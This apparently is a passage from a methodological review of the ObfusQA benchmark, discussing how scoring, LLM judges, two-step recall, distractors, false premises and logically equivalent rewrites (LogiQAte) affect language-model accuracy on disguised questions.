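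In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players teamed up with 16 AI systems, built on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The human players were wrong on 20.0% of their buzzes and the AI systems on 29.4%. One question began by describing a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat. An AI player buzzed in with "Willy Wonka" at 90% confidence, but the answer was Christ. Other questions were harder for the people than for the AI systems, so a question's difficulty for one group poorly predicts its difficulty for the other.

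Quiz app records are a cheaper source of human data. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) uses questions from a Japanese app that shows what proportion of players answered each one correctly, though only in its original wording.

For ObfusQA, the most useful experiment would give people a rewrite first and the base question afterwards. Anyone who misses the base question doesn't know the fact and can be left out. The share of the rest who missed the rewrite would show how much harder the rewording makes the question for people who know the answer. A model's 50% loss would be unremarkable if these people also failed half of the rewrites, but a real weakness if they failed only one in ten.

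### What exact match can and cannot explain

Requiring an exact match could also have lowered the scores. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a question whose listed answer is "Pope", where the reply "Pope, and his relative" counts as wrong. That is defensible, since the reply names a second person. Rejecting GPT-4o's reply to one of the Moon rewrites, "Moon, that white thing", is harder to defend, because it is plainly right even though it doesn't match "The Moon". The normalisation they describe also keeps articles, so "The Pacific Ocean" matches "Pacific Ocean" only if the list of accepted answers includes both.

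Exact match can reject some correct answers without creating a drop in score between base questions and rewrites. Let a be the share of questions that a model answers correctly, and s the share of those correct answers that exact match accepts. The score is a × s. If s is the same for both kinds of question, it cancels out of the relative loss. Exact match inflates the loss only if s is lower for rewrites, which may well happen because rewrites can draw longer or odder replies. For example, a rewrite that asks which planet is largest and whether it is made of rock invites more than a one-word answer.

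Suppose a model is equally accurate on base questions and rewrites, but exact match accepts 95% of its correct answers to base questions and 85% of its correct answers to rewrites. This difference in scoring alone would make its score on the rewrites 11% lower in relative terms. For scoring alone to halve the score, exact match would have to reject more than half of the correct answers to rewrites.

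The few-shot prompt provides a rough check on whether long replies caused most of the drop, because it included an instruction to give only the answer. If they had, the drop should have been much smaller under this prompt. For the five models tested on the full set of questions, the average relative loss was 53% under the zero-shot prompt and 50% under the few-shot one. Claude's score on NEI rewrites, which was surprisingly low at 36.7% under the zero-shot prompt, rose only to 41.4%. This isn't conclusive, since Ghosh and colleagues don't print their zero-shot prompt, which may also have included an instruction to be brief. Still, awkwardly phrased correct answers seem to account for a small part of the loss.

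### Does rigid scoring create sensitivity to wording?

The scoring method has mattered much more in other studies. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the sensitivity to wording that other researchers reported came from how those researchers scored answers.

The study tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Ministral), plus GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model answered questions from six benchmarks using twelve prompt templates, which GPT-4o wrote by paraphrasing the original instructions. The templates differed in how they introduced the task, labelled the options and requested an answer, but the questions stayed the same. All models used deterministic decoding.

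Hua and colleagues then scored the results in two ways. The first method was rule-based and varied by benchmark. For multiple-choice questions, it used the probabilities that a model assigned to the options, not the text the model would have written. For NarrativeQA, which has questions about stories, it counted the words shared between the reply and the correct answer. The second method used an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which received the question, the correct answer and the model's reply and judged whether the reply meant the same as the correct answer.

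On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under rule-based scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Hua and colleagues report a 17-point range under the judge, but twelve scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 can't span more than about 2.5 points, so they probably meant 1.7.

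They also asked whether the templates ranked the models in the same order. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. For K models whose positions in two rankings differ by d₁, d₂ and so on, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (K(K² − 1))

The table gives the average over all pairs of templates. Hua and colleagues applied the rule-based method for multiple-choice questions to only the four open models, so the fair comparison is with the judge's figure for those four models.

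| Benchmark | Rule-based | Judge, same models | Judge, all seven models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | not applicable |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | none | none | 0.81 |

The NarrativeQA comparison covered only four models, and the paper's text gives its rule-based figure as 0.40 instead of 0.59. The judge improved agreement on every benchmark except MATH, where the rule-based method already recognised equivalent mathematical expressions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, agreement rose from 0.15 to 0.90, but much of the rise comes from adding three stronger models that are easy to rank above the others. With the same four models, the figure is 0.50.

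These results show that a bad scoring method can produce most of an apparent effect of wording. They are less relevant to ObfusQA than the title suggests, because the largest differences involve option probabilities, which Ghosh and colleagues didn't use, and because the templates changed the instructions around a question rather than the question itself.

Individual answers can also change without changing the average. Hua and colleagues had people mark one model's replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. The share of questions that received the same verdict every time was 88% on SimpleQA and 52% on GPQA Diamond. Over all six benchmarks it was 73%, so even with human marking, more than a quarter of the questions were right under some templates and wrong under others. A question that the model always gets wrong also counts as consistent, so the 88% may overstate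 how stable its correct answers are. If a model answered a quarter of SimpleQA questions correctly under at least one template, the 12% with mixed verdicts would make up about half of that quarter.

### How reliable the judges are

An LLM judge is itself a language model reading a prompt, so its verdicts may also depend on wording. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured how much. They gave 25 judges 880 items, each under two versions of the instructions. One judge might see "Is this statement factually correct?" and then "Is the following statement accurate?", followed by the same statement. Each judge also received identical instructions twice, because some judges contradict themselves even when nothing has changed. The cost of rewording is then

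ΔJSS = (agreement between the two wordings) − (agreement between identical repeats)

On factual statements, the average was −0.057, meaning that rewording the instructions changed about six more verdicts in a hundred than repeating them did. The average was −0.034 for choosing the more relevant of two passages, −0.045 for choosing the better of two responses, and −0.181 for rating the coherence of a summary from one to five. Judges from the same company tend to share weaknesses, and after allowing for this, Bellibatlu and colleagues could establish an effect larger than 0.02 only for coherence and factual statements. Individual judges varied widely, with −0.016 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and −0.114 for Llama 3 8B on factual statements.

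Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of this benchmark after finding errors, including a template that reversed the meaning of YES and NO and so inflated the disagreement for every judge. A faulty rewrite in ObfusQA would likewise inflate the disagreement for every model tested on it.

These judges had to decide whether a statement was true without seeing a correct answer, which should be harder than checking a short answer against a listed one. When Hua and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge, no model's average accuracy changed by more than 0.8 points.

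Consistent verdicts can still be wrong. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity*. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent of the judges tested for repeatability, scoring 0.992 out of 1, but it had the strongest tendency to favour a response because of its position. On JudgeBench, where one response is objectively better, agreement with the correct label ranged from 64.5% for Qwen 3 8B to 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-4o scored 66.7%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

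Norman and colleagues also report that raw agreement makes judges look better than they are. On MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbot responses, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.511. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about a third, but that much chance agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. Their raw figure leaves out comparisons that people scored as ties, and the kappa presumably includes them, which would explain much of the difference.

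Random mistakes by a judge would make the drop on ObfusQA look smaller. If a model correctly answers 70% of base questions and 35% of rewrites, and the judge reverses 6% of verdicts at random, the measured scores are 67.6% and 36.8%. The measured relative loss is then 46% instead of 50%. A judge that misjudges answers because of the rewrites' wording would be a more serious problem. Showing the judge only the base question, the listed answer and the model's reply would avoid this.

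### False answers and refusals

Under exact match, false answers and refusals both score zero, so Ghosh and colleagues' scores can't show how often models hallucinated on the rewrites and how often they declined to answer.

Their printed replies suggest that these models mostly guessed. Of the 36 replies to the rewrites for Loos, Willis and Estevez, 18 are wrong, and all 18 give a definite answer. The prompts may have encouraged this, since the few-shot prompt required an answer and nothing else, and neither it nor the chain-of-thought prompt included an option to decline.

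Newer models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience in late October 2026 of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, the same firm measured 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of Gemini 4 Argon's progress on the firm's overall index to fewer hallucinations.

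A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model can answer many questions correctly. A leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, from shortly before the release of Claude Fable 5.2, lists MiniCPM5-1B with the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, and Claude Fable 5.1 with the highest accuracy, 67%. MiniCPM5-1B is a tiny model that presumably got its low rate by declining to answer nearly every question it would otherwise have gotten wrong.

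If two models each got 30% of ObfusQA's rewrites right and gave false answers to 59% and 4% of the rest, they would give about 41 and 3 false answers per hundred questions. But AA-Omniscience asks its questions in plain wording, so its rates don't show whether disguising a question makes a model guess more or decline more.

A side analysis by Ghosh and colleagues suggests that some models might decline to answer more often if the prompt allowed it. They estimated the probability that Llama 3.1 8B assigned to knowing the answer, and it was lower for rewrites than for base questions, especially in the DI and CO tiers. Llama 3.1 8B is small and did poorly on ObfusQA, so larger models may behave differently. But if a model's confidence does fall with its accuracy, a prompt that allowed "I don't know" would turn some of its false answers into refusals, and the exact-match score would not reflect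 that improvement.

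## Separate tests of indirect names, distractors and surplus context

Every rewrite in ObfusQA changes several things at once. The DI version of the telephone question replaces a name with a description, adds the year 1876 and mentions two rivals, so a wrong answer could come from the description, the rivals or both. Other researchers have made these changes one at a time, mostly in other kinds of question. Their results give a rough idea of how much of the drop in accuracy each change could cause.

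### Descriptions in place of names

A model has to recall only one fact to answer "Who invented the telephone?" If the question instead describes conversing audibly over long distances, the model has to identify the telephone and then recall who invented it. Researchers call this a two-step or two-hop question, and they call the intermediate item, here the telephone, the bridge.

Two-step questions can lower accuracy even if the model's memory is stable. Suppose a model can resolve 80% of the descriptions in a test and recall 80% of the facts, and that it succeeds and fails on the same ones every time. If success at one step is independent of success at the other, the model correctly answers 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the two-step questions, compared with 80% of the direct questions. Without independence, the score could be anywhere from 60%, if the two kinds of failure never coincide, to 80%, if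 they always do. Famous things are probably easier both to recognise and to recall facts about, so I would expect such a model to score somewhat above 64% in practice.

This calculation assumes that a model that can do each step separately can also do them together, which is often false. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, trace the finding to Press and colleagues, who in 2022 asked GPT-3 models two-step questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. The models often got a question wrong even though they answered both of its steps correctly when asked separately. They called this the compositionality gap, which is the percentage of combined questions that a model gets wrong among those whose separate steps it gets right. With a gap of 40%, the model in the example above would score 0.64 × 0.6, or about 38%.

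Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the gap for later models on four tasks, with 100 examples of each. Two tasks were factual: naming the capital of the country where a park is located, and giving the birth year of a book's author. The other two were arithmetic and translating a word's antonym into Spanish. The overall gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 41% for DeepSeek-V3, which are not reasoning models. It was smaller for two reasoning models, at 18% for o4-mini and 31% for DeepSeek R1. In the Llama 3 family, the gap fell from 72% for the smallest model to 39% for the largest, but the last increase in size, from 70 to 405 billion parameters, brought no improvement.

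In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test that used only facts, chaining them together from Wikidata, a public database, to make questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" They removed chains that offered an obvious shortcut and tested each model only on chains whose individual facts it had answered correctly. With thinking turned off, large open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot's Kimi series and Nvidia's Nemotron series correctly answered 37% to 64% of the two-step questions and at most 12% of those with four or more steps.

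The same models got every two-step question right when the prompt contained the facts, even though Detkov and colleagues had replaced the real names with invented ones and mixed in sixteen decoy chains. So the models could follow a chain of two facts, but they had trouble when they had to retrieve both from memory and combine them without writing anything down.

### How much thinking helps

Newer models do better at two-step recall without thinking, and thinking removes most of the remaining difficulty. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested models on questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" and required an immediate answer:

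| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4 under these conditions. But when Greenblatt enabled thinking, it answered 96.8% of the questions correctly, and more than 95% at every length up to four steps. It got 99.7% of the individual facts right, so with thinking it correctly answered nearly every question it had the facts for.

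Greenblatt's questions are more unusual than any in ObfusQA, since people don't normally identify an element by an inventor's age at death. He chose them partly to prevent shortcuts. He also avoided descriptions such as "the 17th US president", a phrase so common that a model may treat it as another name for Andrew Johnson. ObfusQA contains both common descriptions like this and ones that a model has to work out. "The land Down Under" is practically a name for Australia and probably adds no reasoning step, while the phrase about a quadrennial celebration of athletic prowess adds at least one.

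An informal experiment shows the effect of replacing names one by one. Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 handwritten prompts, with thinking turned off. One question asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor is the one who gave Belgrade's airport its name. Subramani then hid Belgrade behind more and more layers of description:

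| How the question identifies Belgrade | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Astra's accuracy falls from 100% to 20% even though the answer and the last steps are the same in every row. Astra would almost certainly answer correctly if asked directly where Einstein was born, yet adding that one step lowered its accuracy by 42 points. The percentages come from 20 or 50 attempts at each version of a single question, so the difference between 70% and 62% could easily be chance, but the fall from 62% to 20% is too large to be. This is a small version of the NEI tier, without distractors or ambiguity. It shows that descriptions alone can sharply lower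 the accuracy of a model that answers the plain version correctly every time, at least when the model can't reason before answering.

A step's difficulty also depends on the type of bridge. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tested earlier models on questions such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The best models succeeded about 80% of the time when the bridge was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year. A benchmark's average drop therefore depends heavily on which kinds of things it describes indirectly. A set of NEI rewrites that mostly disguised countries would look much easier than one that mostly disguised dates.

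### Why two known facts may not combine

Missing facts do not fully explain the gap. The three small models in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) answered nearly all the individual steps in 20 chains correctly, but only 11 or 12 of the combined questions in their first phrasing. Their typical mistake was to give the intermediate answer, such as "Denmark" when the question asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

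A second phrasing of the combined questions gave similar totals but changed some answers. Gemma 3 1B got 11 of the 20 questions right in each phrasing but only 9 right in both, so it got two right only in the first phrasing and two only in the second. With the number of steps fixed, wording still had some effect, though much less than adding a step did.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, looked for the cause by teaching models facts about fictional people. One fact might be that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, could then recall each fact separately and could usually work out step by step where Russ's spouse was born. But when they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

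The same models often succeeded if both facts had appeared in the same training document, or if one of them was an ordinary fact from the model's original training. For example, a model that had learned that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language. Balesni and colleagues conclude that two-step tests can overstate or understate a model's ability to combine facts. A model may name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" without first identifying John Lennon, because many documents mention the song and Yoko Ono together. But a test with artificially taught facts may make models look more limited than they are.

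Khandelwal and Pavlick found signs of both routes in Llama 3 3B using the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate calculations into words. When the model translated a word's antonym into Spanish, the antonym showed up partway through. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name usually didn't show up, even if the answer was right. So a correct answer to the disguised telephone question wouldn't prove that the model had identified the telephone, because long-distance conversation and Bell appear together often enough for a model to connect them directly. Most of ObfusQA's facts are famous, which probably makes such shortcuts common and the NEI tier easier than a strict two-step test.

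In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the failures. They trained a small eight-layer model from scratch on invented symbols, so they knew exactly what its training data contained. The data included every fact on its own, but only some of the facts also appeared in questions that combined two. The model learned to answer new combined questions if the second fact had already been the second step of a combined question in training. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance however long training lasted.

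According to Zhang and colleagues, this happens because a model processes text in a fixed order, from lower layers to upper ones. The lower layers look up the bridge, so the upper layers would have to look up the second fact. Training on single facts doesn't prepare them for this, because the lower layers find each answer and the upper layers only need to put it into words. Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by running the text through the same layers twice, which lets the lower layers look up the second fact on the second pass. Thinking may help for a similar reason. Once a model has written "telephone", the word is part of the text, and recalling its inventor takes only one step.

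Subramani suspects that a looped design of this kind is behind GPT-6 Astra's improvement, although OpenAI attributes it to greater general intelligence. Scale alone may not be enough to produce such an improvement. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models of every tested size recalled newly taught facts almost perfectly, but they did no better than chance on two-step questions about people left out of the two-step training.

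These results can explain the size of the NEI drop, but perhaps not its pattern across models. Five of the seven models that Ghosh and colleagues tested answer without separate thinking, and a drop of about 40% is well within the range expected for them from two-step tests. But DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, which do think before answering, also lost about 41% of their zero-shot accuracy on NEI rewrites. They should have lost much less if combining the steps were the main difficulty. More likely, many descriptions were too obscure or too misleading to resolve, however long a model thought. However, Ghosh and colleagues tested these two models on only 100 questions, so the comparison is rough.

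### Wrong answers and irrelevant passages

Jia and Liang (2017) added a distractor to reading passages, a sentence that resembled the question but didn't answer it, and the reading systems of the time did much worse. Shi and colleagues (2023) added an irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems, and accuracy fell there too. Neither addition changed the correct answer. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) represents an arithmetic problem as a network of quantities, so that a researcher can add a chosen number of irrelevant ones without changing the number of steps in the solution.

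The most useful recent experiment for interpreting ObfusQA is in *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026). Akimitsu wrote 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one verifiable answer, and a second version of each with a red herring, a passage of typically 37 words that looked relevant but wasn't needed. Both versions came with and without the sentence "Provide a complete explanation," and 38 models answered each of the four resulting versions five times. An LLM judge marked the answers, and a second judge agreed with it on 97.6% of a sample.

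| | No red herring | Red herring | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No request to explain | 55.2% | 43.6% | −11.6 points |
| Request to explain | 62.2% | 49.1% | −13.1 points |

The red herring lowered scores by an average of 12.3 points across both rows, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 18. Scores fell for 37 of the 38 models, and the exception, Claude Sonnet 4, gained 0.2 points. Asking for an explanation improved accuracy by about 6 points but did not reduce the red herring's effect.

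Models that think by default lost about as much accuracy as models that can't think. Models without thinking tended to repeat the same wrong answer all five times, while thinking models switched between answers. Across all models, answers were about as consistent with the red herring as without it, so a researcher who measured stability only by repeating a question would have missed the effect.

Akimitsu's red herrings lowered models' accuracy by about a fifth of its level on the clean problems. In ObfusQA, the three models whose scores appear in full above gave about 29% fewer correct answers in the DI tier than in the NEI tier, and about 23% fewer in the CO tier. These drops are similar in size, so distractors of ordinary strength could plausibly account for most of the loss beyond NEI. The similarity could also be a coincidence, because solving an economics problem is very different from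 recalling a name, and a DI rewrite is not just an NEI rewrite with a distractor added.

DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini fit the same pattern. Their zero-shot scores were about a third lower on DI rewrites than on NEI rewrites, so reasoning doesn't seem to have prevented the drop for them either. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) may help explain this. It found that reasoning models wrote more and became less accurate as distractors more closely resembled the question. Longer distractors did not lead to longer reasoning, so the models apparently weren't writing more just because they had more text to read. They seem to have treated the similar distractors as useful information and used the extra reasoning on them.

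Wrong suggestions did less harm in *SemVerBench* (2026), which tests whether models can work out which versions of a piece of software satisfy a set of rules. In one experiment, 61 hard questions came with a hesitant hint that was right, wrong or uninformative. Wrong hints typically changed at most two of a model's 61 answers, while right hints raised the accuracy of one of Anthropic's Sonnet models from 67% to 97%.

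The difference may be that a model can check a software version against the rules. In the DI version of the telephone question, a model can check whether Edison is the answer only against its own memory of who invented what. Mentioning Edison should do little harm if that memory is firm, but it may change the answer if the model only slightly favours Bell. ObfusQA's scores don't separate these cases, though a test with both weakly and strongly remembered facts could.

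Correct hints had a large benefit in *SemVerBench*. If the true clues in the DI and CO tiers help as much, they could hide much of the distractors' damage to the scores.

### Length by itself

Models score slightly higher on the CO tier than on the DI tier, even though the CO tier contains much more surplus text. Two other lines of work make this less surprising.

*The First Drop of Ink* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to find an answer in a large collection of passages. One passage contained the answer, and the others were either plainly irrelevant or "hard" distractors, which were easy to mistake for useful passages. The proportion of hard distractors varied while the total length stayed fixed, so the experiment separates the effect of distractors from the effect of length, which ObfusQA mixes. In most settings, the first 10% of hard distractors caused much more than 10% of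 the loss in performance. If this also holds within a single question, one or two plausible rivals in a DI rewrite may cause most of the harm that distractors can cause, and another fifty tokens of digression would add little.

Extra text can also improve accuracy. Greenblatt appended the numbers from 1 to 300 to his questions, which gave the models no useful information but more tokens to process before they answered. On two-step questions, this raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% and Opus 4's from 17% to 31%. Repeating the question several times had a similar effect. The CO tier's additions, such as the pavlova and the Great Emu War, are more distracting than a row of numbers and come before the question rather than after it. Still, Greenblatt's result rules out the simplest explanation of the CO tier's difficulty, that every additional token makes a question slightly harder.

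Position and content probably matter more than length. In tests by Detkov and colleagues, models answered two-step questions without difficulty despite sixteen decoy chains when the prompt stated the right facts. ObfusQA prompts never state the right fact, so a model has to recall it amid the surplus text instead of finding it in the prompt. None of these experiments reproduces that situation exactly. A direct test would be easy to run by adding true but irrelevant sentences to plain trivia questions, keeping every name, and checking whether accuracy falls.

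### Questions that contain a false claim

The red herrings in the CO tier go beyond distraction, because a false claim in a question may deserve a correction.

The best reply to a question containing a misleading claim depends on whether the question rests on that claim. "Why did Edison invent the telephone?" has no right answer because it assumes something false, and the best reply is that Bell, not Edison, is credited with the invention. A question that asks who invented the telephone and remarks that it may have happened in Europe can still be answered, and the best reply names Bell and perhaps corrects the remark. Questions like the CO rewrite that misplaces Australia's highest court fall between these cases, and a reader who notices the mistake might reasonably point it out before answering.

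Exact match scores all such corrections as zero, so a low CO score could partly reflect replies that were better than the expected answer. There were probably few of these, since the printed examples are mostly bare names.

In tests, many models tend to answer questions with false premises when they should object. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited a language model that runs on people's own devices. The audit included 110 questions with a false premise, such as a request for some property of a thing that doesn't exist. The model made up an answer to 69.1% of them. Three other small models did so far less often, at about 26% for a Gemma model, 13% for a Llama model and 7% for a Ministral model. The audited model also declined only 0.7% of 150 ordinary questions.

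These differences between models of similar size suggest that training matters more than capability here. They also mean that the same false claim could affect two models' CO scores in opposite ways, because a model that never questions a premise will still name someone and may be right, while a more careful model may dispute the claim and score nothing.

Telling a model to look for false premises can also make it challenge sound questions. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 120 questions with false premises and 120 sound ones. When told to point out any false assumption instead of answering, the model challenged 74% of the false premises, but also 57% of the sound questions. One response wrongly stated that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. The model's corrections matched the reference answers for only 47% of the questions with false premises.

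A more selective method used a separate detector, trained on the model's internal activity, to decide which questions to challenge. When the detector selected 35% of questions, the model disputed 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions. This was clearly better than selecting the same number at random, which gave 26% and 20%, but the method still missed more than half of the false premises.

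The form of the request may also matter. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) reports that models often fail to correct a claim they know to be false when it appears inside a routine task. One of its example prompts asks for a discussion of the controversy when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2019, though the actual release was in 2023. A CO rewrite similarly places the false claim in an aside, while the reader's attention is on something else.

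Most of these figures come from small models, and the largest current ones may well be better at spotting false premises.

### What would separate the ingredients

Here is how the ingredients map onto the tiers, with the effect that the separate tests suggest.

| Ingredient | Where ObfusQA uses it | Likely effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description in place of a name | All three tiers | Large without thinking; much smaller with thinking, if the description is clear |
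| True clue | Many DI and CO rewrites | Raises scores, possibly by a lot |
| Plausible wrong answer | DI, and some CO rewrites | Moderate, with or without thinking |
| Irrelevant true detail | CO, and a little in DI | Small or none from length alone |
| False claim | CO by design, others by accident | Varies by model, and depends on the scoring |

All three tiers contain descriptions, so the benchmark can't show how any other ingredient affects a question that keeps its names. Finding out would take a factorial design, with every ingredient tested alone and in every combination with the others. Akimitsu's experiment is a small example, with two ingredients and four versions. Testing ObfusQA's four ingredients other than clues would take 2⁴ = 16 versions of each question, or 4,096 questions for the 256 base questions. ObfusQA covers roughly four of the 16 combinations. Treating clues as a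 separate fifth ingredient would double the number of versions to 32.

For descriptions and wrong answers, the four versions of the telephone question might be:

- "Who invented the telephone?"
- "Who invented the device that lets people converse over long distances?"
- "Who invented the telephone, at a time when Thomas Edison was also working on electrical devices?"
- The second question with the clause about Edison added.

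With all four, a researcher can check whether the two ingredients make each other worse. The usual measure is the interaction, where A stands for accuracy:

interaction = A(both) − A(description only) − A(rival only) + A(neither)

Whether a description and a rival together do more or less harm than expected can depend on whether their separate effects are added or multiplied. Suppose the scores are 80% with neither, 40% with the description alone, 60% with the rival alone and 25% with both. The description lowers the score by 40 points and the rival by 20, so adding the effects predicts 20% for the combination. The actual score is 5 points higher, which is an interaction of +5 points. In proportional terms, the description halves the score and the rival reduces it by a quarter, so multiplying the effects predicts 80% × 0.5 × 0.75 = 30%, which is 5 points above the actual score.

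The researcher should therefore choose the standard before seeing the results. Multiplication is more natural for descriptions, because a model has to succeed at two steps in sequence.

Interactions are also hard to measure precisely. With 256 questions and the scores above, the interaction would have a standard error of nearly 6 points if the answers to the four versions were independent, so an effect of 5 points could easily be due to chance. Using the same facts in every version should reduce the error, because differences in difficulty between facts partly cancel out. The full set of sixteen versions would also help, since it repeats the comparison four times, with surplus detail, a false claim, both or neither.

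The design would need a few additions to test whether a model's knowledge is stable. Researchers could ask about each step separately, for example "What device lets people converse over long distances?" If a model fails that question, its failure on the disguised version is no evidence about its memory of Bell. Researchers could then compare the score on the remaining questions with the score predicted from the separate steps, as Detkov and colleagues did. They should also test every model that has a thinking mode with that mode on and off, since thinking seems to make a large difference for descriptions and almost none for red herrings.

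The test should also control for length, for example by pairing a question that contains a 40-word red herring with one that contains 40 harmless words. Each condition should include several rewrites by different writers or models, because a single rewrite can't separate the effect of an indirect name, distractor or surplus context from that of an unlucky phrasing. Finally, the scoring should record wrong names, refusals and corrections separately, and note whether each wrong name was one of the rivals in the question. If models answer "Edison" much more often when the question mentions him than when it doesn't, the distractor is causing the errors. If they mostly give other wrong names, the indirect description is the more likely cause.

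## Rewrites guaranteed to keep the answer: logic problems and language puzzles

ObfusQA's reviewers had to judge whether each rewrite kept the listed answer, and they missed some that did not. In some subjects, a rule can replace that judgement. If every step of a rewrite follows a law of logic or swaps symbols according to a fixed key, the answer stays the same. Borah and colleagues aimed for this guarantee with LogiQAte, their benchmark of disguised reasoning problems, and Logifus, the method that produces the rewrites. All four people behind ObfusQAte worked on LogiQAte.

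### A rewrite by the laws of logic

One of their examples is "If it rains, the ground gets wet." Here P stands for "it rains" and Q for "the ground gets wet". The symbol ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and → means "if ... then".

1. The original sentence is P → Q.
2. It is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is equivalent to ¬P ∨ Q.
3. Two negations cancel out, so this is equivalent to ¬P ∨ ¬¬Q.
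4. By De Morgan's law, "not A or not B" is equivalent to "not both A and B". This gives ¬(P ∧ ¬Q).

In English, the result is "It is not the case that it rains and the ground fails to get wet." This sentence is true in exactly the same circumstances as the original, so the same conclusions follow from it.

LogiQAte has 1,108 questions in four tasks:

| Task | Questions | What the rewrite does |
| --- | --- | --- |
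| First-order logic (does a conclusion follow from some premises?) | 272 | Restates the premises using logical laws |
| Family relations | 300 | Replaces a word such as "father" with an indirect description, at two levels of difficulty |
| Number series | 284 | Replaces numbers with code words or codes |
| Directions | 252 | Adds detours that cancel out |

For example, a walk of 5 km north and 3 km east becomes 6 km north, 4 km east, 6 km south, 3 km east, 4 km west and 5 km north, which ends in the same place. In the number series, 4 becomes "Mars", 403 (the sum of the character codes in "Mars"), or a standard 32-character hash of the digit. The printed examples include the key to the symbols, so a model can decode them before looking for the pattern.

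These are the zero-shot scores, in percent, before and after rewriting. The family column shows the base score and then the two levels.

| Model | Logic | Family | Series | Directions | Average relative loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 98 → 56 | 52 → 46, 45 | 77 → 60 | 64 → 44 | 27.0% |
| o4-mini | 92 → 68 | 69 → 59, 41 | 60 → 57 | 62 → 45 | 21.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 77 → 61 | 42 → 26, 19 | 55 → 53 | 59 → 37 | 27.5% |
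| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78 → 68 | 51 → 35, 19 | 15 → 2 | 52 → 41 | 42.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82 → 69 | 49 → 26, 21 | 28 → 6 | 29 → 17 | 47.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86 → 74 | 57 → 37, 27 | 24 → 4 | 29 → 14 | 47.6% |

Only the first four models reason before answering. GPT-5 looks much steadier than GPT-4o in the last column, partly because relative loss makes drops from low scores look larger. GPT-4o's fall from 24% to 4% on number series, for example, is a relative loss of 83%. Averaged over the four tasks, GPT-5 lost about 21 percentage points and GPT-4o about 18.

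In the logic column, GPT-5 has the highest score of the six models before rewriting and the lowest afterwards, when its 56% is barely better than guessing between true and false. If the rewrites really are equivalent to the originals, it is hard to explain why the model that did best on the originals did worst on the rewrites.

### Which of the rewrites follow a rule

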